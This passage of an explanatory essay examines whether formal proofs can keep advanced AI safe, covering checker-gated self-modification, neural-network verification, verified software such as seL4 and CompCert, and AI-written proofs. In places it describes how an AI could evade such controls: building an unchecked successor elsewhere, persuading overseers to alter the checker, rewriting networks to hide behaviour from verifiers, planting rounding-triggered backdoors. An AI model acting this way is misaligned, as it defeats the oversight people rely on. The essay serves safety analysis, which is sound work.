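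If T is sound and the checker works, every version that runs satisfies the specification in the model. The versions don't have to trust each other or themselves. People trust T from outside the system, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly argues that if changes have to carry proofs, people can prove properties even of systems that inspect and modify themselves.

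The same idea solves A's problem with B. If a checker sits between B and the valve, and passes on a command only when it comes with a valid proof that the command is safe, A doesn't have to conclude that B's proofs are right. A only has to show that B can't reach the valve any other way. Some changes don't need a new proof. The filter that blocks a forbidden output works for any program R, so R can rewrite itself any number of times behind the filter.

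This approach will reject some good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate meant to accept only updates that are improvements. The paper constructs an update that checks the gate's verdict on itself, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that never wrongly accepts an update has to reject this one, and so misses a real improvement. The paper also shows that any gate relying on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many improvements. The Gödel machine has this limitation too. As with other sound but incomplete verifiers, the limitation seems acceptable when the AI is dangerous.

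Replacing the proofs with timed tests is riskier. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise a system's test score while making it worse, without anyone trying to cheat. The first version solves all ten tasks correctly but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the system fast enough at one more task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can do only five of the tasks. Requiring a new proof for each update prevents this drift only if the proof shows that the new version meets the original specification, not merely that it improves on the previous version by some convenient measure.

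Gumbau Mezquita objects that pausing for a fresh check gives no general guarantee that the check will succeed. That is true, but if the check fails, the AI keeps its old code. The danger he identifies in not pausing is more serious, because a new version could start work and do harm before the check is finished.

### What must not change

For this to work, the AI must not be able to change:

- the checker, or the hardware that it runs on;
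- the axioms and rules of T;
- the specification;
- the formal description of what the AI's code does when it runs;
- the mechanism that stops unapproved code from running.

The last of these has to cover more than the AI's program files. Moser and colleagues count new prompts, new model checkpoints and new rules for using tools as self-updates. An agent that leaves itself notes can change its later behaviour without changing its code, so either the proof has to hold for any notes it might write, or the notes need checking too. The AI might also leave its code unchanged and build a successor on someone else's computer, where there is no checker.

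Weaver suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite, so that the theory T it uses for proofs stays fixed. The machine then cannot adopt a stronger theory, even if that would help it find better proofs. This restriction is hard to avoid, because a proof in T that a stronger theory is consistent would also prove T's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless T is inconsistent.

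People will sometimes need to change the protected parts, as when Lean's developers had to repair its kernel in the summer of 2026. They may also discover that the specification was wrong. An AI that can't get a change past the checker might try to persuade them that the checker needs repairing, a form of the manipulation Demski warns about. The formal voting procedure that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest would make this harder, but the AI could still try to persuade the voters.

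## Can the properties of a trained neural network be proved?

A fixed checker can approve an AI's next version only if something can produce a proof about that version. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, and proofs about them are much harder to find than proofs about hand-written programs. The tank's controller contains the number 95 because an engineer subtracted the greatest inflow, 5 litres, from the capacity, and the induction proof follows the same reasoning. In a neural network, training rather than an engineer sets the numbers, called *parameters*. It adjusts them in small steps until the outputs are good, and leaves no record of why any parameter has its value.

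A network is still a precise, very long formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so people can prove things about it without knowing why it works. The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of calculation.

### Pushing an interval through a network

Suppose a small network controls the tank. It receives the sensor's reading r and outputs y, the number of litres to add. Each of its two neurons applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

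- h₁ = ReLU(100 − r)
- h₂ = ReLU(95 − r)
- y = h₁ − h₂

At a reading of 92, h₁ is 8 and h₂ is 3, so the network adds 5 litres. At 97 it adds 3. We want to prove that it never adds more than 5 litres at any reading from 90 to 100. There are infinitely many such readings, so instead of trying them one by one, a verifier can push the whole interval through the network:

1. 100 − r lies between 0 and 10, so h₁ does too.
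2. 95 − r lies between −5 and 5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 5.
3. Therefore y is at most 10 − 0 = 10 and at least 0 − 5 = −5.

These bounds are sound, but they don't prove the property, because 10 is more than 5. The true range of y is 0 to 5. The bounds are loose because h₁ is 10 only at a reading of 90, where h₂ is 5, not 0. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same reading.

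The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at 95. For readings up to 95, both neurons are on, so y = (100 − r) − (95 − r) = 5. For readings above 95, the second neuron is off, so y = 100 − r, which is less than 5. The property holds in both cases.

Sometimes a verifier can avoid the split by bounding each neuron with straight lines. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so h₂ is at least 95 − r, and y is at most (100 − r) − (95 − r) = 5. The choice of line matters, because using the fact that h₂ is at least 0 instead gives the useless bound of 10 again. The CROWN method carries these bounds through all the layers of a network, and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for the lines that give the tightest bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes both.

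Real training would not produce such tidy numbers. If the trained network computed 1.01 × h₁ − h₂, it would add 5.1 litres at a reading of 90, and the property would be false.

### Depth and splitting

Interval bounds get looser with every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds y₁ and y₂. The result is always 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But the interval method bounds y₁ and y₂ separately, each between −2 and 2, so it puts their sum between −4 and 4, twice as wide as the true range. If a network alternated sums and differences like this for 20 layers, the intervals would be 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

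The same thing happened in their experiments. To save memory, they divided the calculation between two graphics processors, which forced them to use plain intervals in parts of the network. For a digit-recognition network with two layers, the bounds matched CROWN's almost exactly. With four layers they differed from CROWN's by up to 5.6, and with six by almost 800. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose rarely prove anything.

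Splitting tightens the bounds again, but each neuron that may be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a standard test for verifiers, have 300 neurons each, which could produce up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. A verifier usually needs far fewer because it splits one neuron at a time and stops splitting a case once the bounds settle it. Even so, the first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

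### How hard is it in the worst case?

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) is 0 if this condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can add up one such term for every condition, and use extra neurons to rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Its output is then the number of failed conditions, so determining whether the output can be 0 solves the puzzle.

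Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding an input that violates the property. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem, which is *coNP-complete*. This distinction matters for the hope that people could check a superintelligence's proofs even if they could never find them. A violation is easy to check by running the network on it, but unless a widely believed conjecture is false, some true properties of networks have no short proof. Even a proof checker that needs little time per line could not finish a proof with 10⁹⁰ lines.

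For transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, the known results are worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position attends to exactly one other position. It proves that even deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which under standard assumptions means that no algorithm can do it in less than doubly exponential time. This is because a small transformer can count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, a number with 309 digits when N is 10, so the shortest input it accepts may be extremely long.

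This result allows inputs of any length, but language models can read only a limited amount of text. With a limit, the problem is no longer EXPSPACE-complete, though it can still be far too hard. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats a model as a black box may have to try every text up to the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

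*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies similar reasoning to safety. It considers AI systems flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function on a given finite set of inputs, and argues that verifying that such a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete, even if small errors are tolerated. Yao concludes that for powerful AI the check could take longer than the age of the universe, so people must limit AI's capability, accept some risk or find a new approach to safety.

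But, like the undecidability theorems, these results concern the worst case, so the network that developers have trained may still be feasible to verify. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Researchers test their verification tools with a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network as an equivalent one that is harder to verify. An AI trying to hide something from a verifier could presumably rewrite a network in the same way.

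Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network classifies 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly, compared with more than 95 per cent for ordinary networks. For 66 per cent of the images, a verifier can prove that the network would still answer correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Training a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8/255 lowers its accuracy to 57 per cent and the provable share to 35 per cent.

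### What the best tools can handle

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised straight-line bounds with splitting, won in both years.

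The results look impressive at first. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. Second place, with 3,108, went to a tool that its developers had built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. The networks and properties, however, are modest:

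| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The simulated drone remains stable within a given region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice to pilots obeys ten rules about five measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same |
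| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values leave the label the same |

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues contrast competition networks with language models that have hundreds of billions of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would be about 700 times as large as VGG-16 and more than a million times as large as the vision transformers. The designers of those transformers made them shallow and narrow so that verification tools would have a chance of verifying them.

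The range of inputs a property covers may be a bigger problem than size. Most of the properties in the table concern a small region of inputs around a known example, or a handful of physical measurements. But "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" concerns every conversation that anyone might have with the model, and nobody can confine those to a small region of inputs.

The sentence classifier shows how far verification of language has come. One version detects when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers then generate rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them, and use verifiers to try to prove that everything in the box gets the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording the researchers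 didn't include may fall outside the box.

Some research proves properties of the internals of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on where GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, directs its attention when its input varies slightly. The proofs cover the first two of the model's 12 layers, but not the text it produces. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle larger networks at all.

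Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-place tool produced 94 results that were incorrect or reported a violation without valid evidence, and the winner produced one. Competitors do not yet have to supply a proof that a separate checker could test, so users have to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a long-term goal.

### Proofs that fail on real hardware

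Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers round. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs a computer processes together.

*No Soundness in the Real World* describes how an attacker could exploit this. The researchers took a digit-recognition network and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and switches on a hidden behaviour if the result is unusual. One network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another got 98.11 per cent right when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11 per cent when it handled one. Several of the verifiers' developers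 had taken care over rounding, but all eight verifiers in the study missed at least some of the hidden behaviours, because their bounds were correct for the ideal network and not for the one that ran.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already constructed images that fool networks whose robustness a verifier had supposedly proved. Without an attacker, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when a network is close to violating the property. But a superintelligence that designs its successor's parameters would be well placed to plant such a switch.

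Engineers can remedy this in two ways. They can fix the precision and order of every operation and prove the property for exactly that arrangement, or they can use whole-number arithmetic, where they can account for all the rounding. Both remedies move details of the computer from the trusted base into the model.

### Using an understanding of the network

The methods so far treat a network's parameters as arbitrary numbers. If people knew how the network worked, a proof might skip most cases. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a network has learned.

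"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studied 151 very small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four places, a brute-force proof runs the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. If researchers have found that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, they only need to prove limits on how much attention the other numbers can attract and how much they can disturb the copying. The paper compared 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees.

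The main obstacle was that the explanation left out many small irregularities in the trained network. These look like noise and probably cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the same direction. In a deep network these allowances add up, much as the intervals do. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the approach to small networks that had learned a kind of abstract multiplication, and could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. This kind of guarantee would not be enough for a dangerous AI, because a catastrophe could be among the 5 per cent of cases in which it allows errors.

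The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, would give up certainty instead. Its researchers study *heuristic arguments*, which estimate how a network behaves by presuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. In the earlier example, y₁ + y₂ always equals 2x₁. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Presuming that y₁ and y₂ are unrelated too gives a standard deviation of about 1.15 for their sum, which is the true value, whereas the interval for the same sum was twice as wide as it should have been. Noise that cancels out is therefore much less of a problem for heuristic arguments than for proofs.

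The drawback is that a new argument can overturn the estimate, which cannot happen to a valid proof. As with rare bugs in proof checkers, an estimate of how often a network fails also offers little protection against an adversary who searches for the failures.

Both approaches become more useful as people understand more of what happens inside a network, but the prospects for a full understanding have worsened. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools to help monitor its models, though Lindsey doesn't yet consider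 them reliable enough to be the main defence. They may well catch a misbehaving AI, but a plausible translation of some of its activity doesn't bound what the rest of the network can do, and a compact proof needs that bound.

### Checking what the network produces

A proof about the network itself is often unnecessary. The small interlock that stops any controller from overfilling the tank also works when the controller is a neural network, and the network's rounding errors don't affect it.

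Engineers call this kind of wrapper a *shield*. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found eight families of methods in use, including shields. They also found that scaling to large and complex models was a persistent problem across the field. Shields largely avoid this problem because the computation needed for the check depends on the output and the property, and hardly at all on the size of the network.

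The same idea works when the output is reasoning. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that networks could propose invariants, such as the tank's v(n) ≤ 100, for formal tools to check. Similarly, an AI that nobody can verify could supply proof-carrying code.

This approach works best when a short calculation can show whether an output is acceptable, as with a valve setting, a timetable or a proof. Many of the things people would want from a superintelligence can't be checked this way. If it advises a government on how to respond to a pandemic, no formula separates good advice from advice that serves the AI's own ends.

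## What have proofs about real software guaranteed, and where have they failed?

The interlock, the filter and the proof checker are ordinary programs, small enough for people to verify. A plan to surround an unverified AI with them therefore depends on how well proofs about software hold up in practice. Engineers have run verified software for more than 15 years, and researchers have spent years trying to break it, which provides some evidence.

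### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein proved its *functional correctness*, which Tolmach and Klaus summarise as the code doing exactly what its specification says for every input.

The proof works by *refinement*. The specification describes what the kernel may do in response to each request from a program, without saying how. The team then proved that

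behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

so anything that is true of every behaviour in the specification is also true of the code. The proof also rules out several common kinds of bug, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

Refinement alone does not protect secrets. If the specification allows a request to return any number, the code could return part of another program's password and still comply. Klein's colleagues had to remove this kind of freedom from the specification before they could prove, in 2013, that seL4 can stop information from leaking between programs.

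The original proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing methods and tools. It has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The work also improved the kernel, because the team found 160 bugs in the stage that dealt with the C code. Only 16 of them had turned up in testing and early use.

The 2009 proof assumed that the following were correct:

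- the compiler that translates the C code into machine instructions;
- about 600 lines of code written directly in assembly language;
- the code that starts the kernel;
- the hardware, including the kernel's management of the processor's caches.

In 2013 researchers extended the proof to the compiled kernel on ARM processors, so users of those machines no longer have to trust the compiler. Most of the other assumptions remain. Users also have to either trust any device that can write to memory without going through the processor or prevent it from doing so.

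### The CompCert compiler

Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it once, for every program it will compile. Xavier Leroy did this with CompCert, a C compiler. Its main theorem is that if a source program has a well-defined meaning and CompCert compiles it successfully, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. C does not define the effect of some mistakes, such as reading past the end of an array, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that makes one of them.

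By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times as many lines as the compiler. The trusted base includes the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, the Coq proof checker, the tools that turn the verified code into a running program, and the assembler and linker. In early versions it also included much of the *front end*, which reads the source code and works out what each expression means.

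In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) gave CompCert an unusually hard test. They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. If the compiled versions behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

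CompCert also miscompiled some programs at first. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's front end treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295, so the comparison came out false in the compiled program. Yang and colleagues found six bugs of this kind, all in the unverified front end.

Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction can hold only a 16-bit number, from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert generated the instruction with the number −44,432. The proof was still valid for the modeled processor, which had no such limit. The assembler rejected the code.

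Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code bugs in CompCert and found none in the verified part. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes their remark that CompCert lacked the bugs they found in the middle end of all other compilers, which is where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. After the bug reports, Leroy also extended the verified part to cover the conversions between number types that had gone wrong.

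John Regehr, who worked on Csmith, later returned to testing CompCert. He pointed out that anyone who wants to be confident in CompCert must either check that the formal descriptions of C and the processor are right, or compare its output with other compilers' output.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A compiler runs on one machine and produces a file. Distributed systems are harder to get right, because several computers have to agree while messages arrive late or go missing. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three that came with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return incorrect results:

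| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

A shim packs requests into messages, sends them and saves data to disk. The proofs assumed that it did this correctly. In Verdi, a flaw in how the shim packed messages let a client slip extra commands into a request. The verified part then executed those commands, as its specification required.

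The specifications could guarantee too little or too much. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's course notes on the paper, gives an example of a guarantee that might be missing, which is that the system will carry out a repeated request at most once. If a customer's computer resends an order because the first confirmation got lost, a system without that guarantee might charge the customer twice and still meet its specification.

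The two bugs in the tools were in some ways the worst, because they could make IronFleet's build system report that an incorrect program had passed verification. One of them did so when the prover crashed. A bug like this can invalidate every proof the tool has handled.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking specifically for errors in the verified systems' protocols, which handle the difficult task of reaching agreement. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of their paper, stressed that they found none. They also examined known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found that protocol errors were common. Jones (2017) objected in the same discussion that people should instead compare techniques by how reliable the software is for a given budget, and that the developers of an ordinary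 system could have spent 20 person-years on testing.

That was a strong objection when proofs were expensive. It matters less for a system that has to withstand a superintelligence, because more testing would still cover only a sample of what the superintelligence might try.

### Spectre

The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploited something that was missing from most models of processors. Suppose that a program stores a list of 16 numbers, and always checks that i is less than 16 before it reads item i. One can prove that it never reads past the end of the list. But waiting for such checks is slow, so modern processors predict the outcome and carry on, then undo the work if the prediction was wrong. An attacker can exploit this in five steps:

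1. The attacker sends many valid values of i, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker sends i = 1,000. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever is at that position in memory, perhaps a byte of a password with the value 42.
3. The program's next instruction uses this value to look something up in a second table, so the processor copies entry 42 of that table into its cache, a small and very fast memory.
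4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but entry 42 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each entry of the second table. Entry 42 is the fastest, which reveals the byte.

The usual formal model of a processor describes how each instruction changes the registers and memory. The forbidden read never happens in that model, so the proof is correct, as it was with the row-hammer attacks, but the password still leaks. Spectre didn't contradict seL4's 2013 proof about secrets either, because that proof explicitly excluded leaks through timing.

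Processors had worked this way since the 1990s. One gap in the model affected every verified program that handled secrets on such chips, whatever its proof. Researchers have since written models that include these predictions, and a proof in such a model can rule out Spectre. But the proof covers only the kinds of prediction the model describes, and researchers have kept finding new variants.

### What AI did to the cost

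*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that AI would make proofs much cheaper and bring formal verification into the mainstream. The cost soon fell for curve25519-dalek, a widely used cryptographic library. Verifying it had taken three people five months, but *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $467. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution, because people supplied the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts about the underlying mathematics. But the AI worked out all of the internal specifications and proofs without changing the code that runs.

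The remaining errors resemble the earlier ones. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One component, an encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, had a defect that its proof could not reveal, because the specification did not match the FrodoKEM standard. Standard test cases, trials with other software and human review of the specifications caught errors that the proofs had missed. The paper suggests that standards bodies publish their standards as formal specifications, so that nobody has to translate them from prose.

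### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem released a much larger set of proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that crash it.

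A fuzz test already contains a rough specification, since its author has decided which part of the library to call and what should never happen. The team turned 239 of these test entry points into theorems that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

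The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and produced 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives 600,000 lines as a typical proof size for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

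The theorems have several limits besides the size of the input. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common in computers and phones than x86 or ARM. Each program runs alone in a single thread, so the proofs don't address errors that occur when two threads change the same data at once. The proofs also assume a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux, and they don't cover functions that the fuzz test never calls.

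Even within these limits, a program can avoid crashing and still be wrong. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the theorem. For a few programs the team proved more, for instance that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

RISC-V was probably chosen for convenience, since x86 has a larger and messier set of instructions. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, which he believed to be the first of its kind. Leip's reasons for working on compiled programs are that nobody has to trust the compiler and that the same method works for any programming language.

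### AlphaProof Code and Signal

Google DeepMind's project, announced in November, covers far less software but proves more about it. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proved properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. These properties include *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft. The proofs apply to the machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that most phones use.

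The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the formal description of AArch64. At 50 lines to a page, the trusted part would fill more than 500 pages. A careful reader could get through it, but few people will.

Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1 per cent of the code. He also reports that DeepMind tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, which would have been impossible if the specifications had been so weak that any program satisfied them. However, two bugs are a small sample, and DeepMind already knew about both.

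EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind verified a small test program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages using libsignal's code. The theorem does not cover group chats, the Signal app's screens or the phone's operating system. Someone who installs spyware on a phone can read the messages without breaking the encryption.

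The trusted bases of the two projects have a similar structure:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | No-crash properties that the team derived from fuzz tests | Security properties in Lean, which an AI agent wrote with human guidance |
| Model of the machine | RISC-V instructions, Linux and a fixed amount of memory | AArch64 instructions |
| Proof checker | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel |
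| Further assumptions | The program runs in a single thread and the input is under 64 megabytes | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve |
| Hardware | The chip behaves like the model, and so does the computer that checks the proofs | The same |

Neither list includes the AI that wrote the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expected this advantage from proof-carrying code, and it now extends to millions of lines. But bugs in proof checkers matter more when an AI writes that much proof. And a model that covers only a processor's instructions can't rule out an attack like Spectre.

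AI can also help to shrink a trusted base. Many verification tools hand difficult steps to a *solver*, a large, complicated program, and accept its answer without checking it. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for solvers' answers. For the libraries tested, these checkers removed the solver Z3 from the trusted base of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, so an AI could no longer exploit a bug in Z3 to get a false proof accepted. The paper acknowledges that the specifications, and the tools that protect them, are still the weaker link.

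### When AI writes the model

Anthropic and DeepMind each used the same description of a processor for all the programs they verified. Many systems need their own description, especially when several computers or threads interact, and AI has been much less reliable at writing these descriptions.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could read the code of 11 real systems and write a formal model of each. The AI wrote the models in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to check their designs. Software then graded each model on whether its syntax was valid, whether it ran without errors, whether it matched the real system, and whether it had the safety and progress properties that the system should have.

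To measure the match, Cheng and colleagues ran the real system, recorded what it did, and checked whether the model could have done the same. The score, called *conformance*, is the share of the code's actions that the model reproduced without error. The AI models of 2025 scored 80 to 100 per cent on a spinlock, a simple lock that lets only one thread at a time use some data. On Etcd, the distributed database, most of their attempts did not run well enough to be tested for conformance, and the best scored 15 per cent.

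On this benchmark, AI-written models averaged the 46 per cent conformance mentioned earlier, despite almost perfect syntax. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, written by the benchmark's creators, discusses these later results. daily.dev's summary of the article, which has the same title, gives an average score of about 41 per cent for the required properties. Some of the AI-written models could enter states that the real system never reaches, and others could not enter states that it always reaches.

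Tolmach and Klaus give an example from ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate. When a server changes its vote in a leader election, the real code overwrites the old vote, but an AI's model of the code kept both. A proof about the model might therefore not hold for the real code, and a proof checker can't detect the mismatch.

These models are still useful for finding bugs, and Cheng and colleagues used some to reproduce known bugs in five systems. An engineer can confirm a suspected bug by triggering it in the real system. There is no similar test for a proof that there are no bugs, so the proof's value depends entirely on the model's accuracy. Tolmach and Klaus therefore recommend translating code into a model mechanically where possible, because fixing a faulty translation rule fixes the error in every program's model.

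### Inside and outside the proved part

The studies of CompCert and the three distributed systems found 24 bugs in total, none of them in the proved part. Eleven were in shims, six were in CompCert's unverified front end, three came from specifications, two came from a wrong description of a processor, and two came from verification tools. Spectre and the FrodoKEM defect also lay outside what had been proved. The proofs from October and November 2026 are too recent to have much of a record.

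A count of zero is less surprising than it sounds, because a proved property can't fail if the model is accurate and the checker is sound. Any failure must come from somewhere else. It wasn't obvious in advance that this would hold so well for real systems, since a team might have misunderstood its own proof or proved only something trivial. But the verified parts included a compiler's optimisations and the protocols for reaching agreement, where ordinary software has many of its worst bugs.

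The sample is small, though, and most of these failures were accidents that friendly researchers found. Fonseca and colleagues noted that the false assumptions behind the 16 bugs they found concerned only a small fraction of the trusted base, mostly where verified and unverified code met. They used this to build a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16. An attacker can use the same assumptions to decide where to look for bugs.

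Engineers have often responded to such failures by moving more of the trusted base into the proof. Leroy did this with part of CompCert's front end, the seL4 researchers did it with the compiled kernel, and AI now makes it practical for many other programs. This works for software, such as a shim, a compiler or a solver, but not for the chip or the specification. Someone has to compare the chip with its model by experiment, and the specification with what people want.

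## Can a proof reach from a model to the physical world?

A chip is fairly easy to compare with its model, because the manufacturer designed it to behave as the model does. A superintelligence would also affect people, living cells and economies, which nobody designed. Critics have argued since the 1980s that a proof can't cover such things, or even the chip, and they are right that a proof alone can't. But engineers have long trusted calculations about bridges and aircraft, so it matters how much confidence a proof can give alongside evidence that the model fits.

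### A false alarm at moonrise

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The people who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station was picking up radar signals that had bounced off the rising moon.

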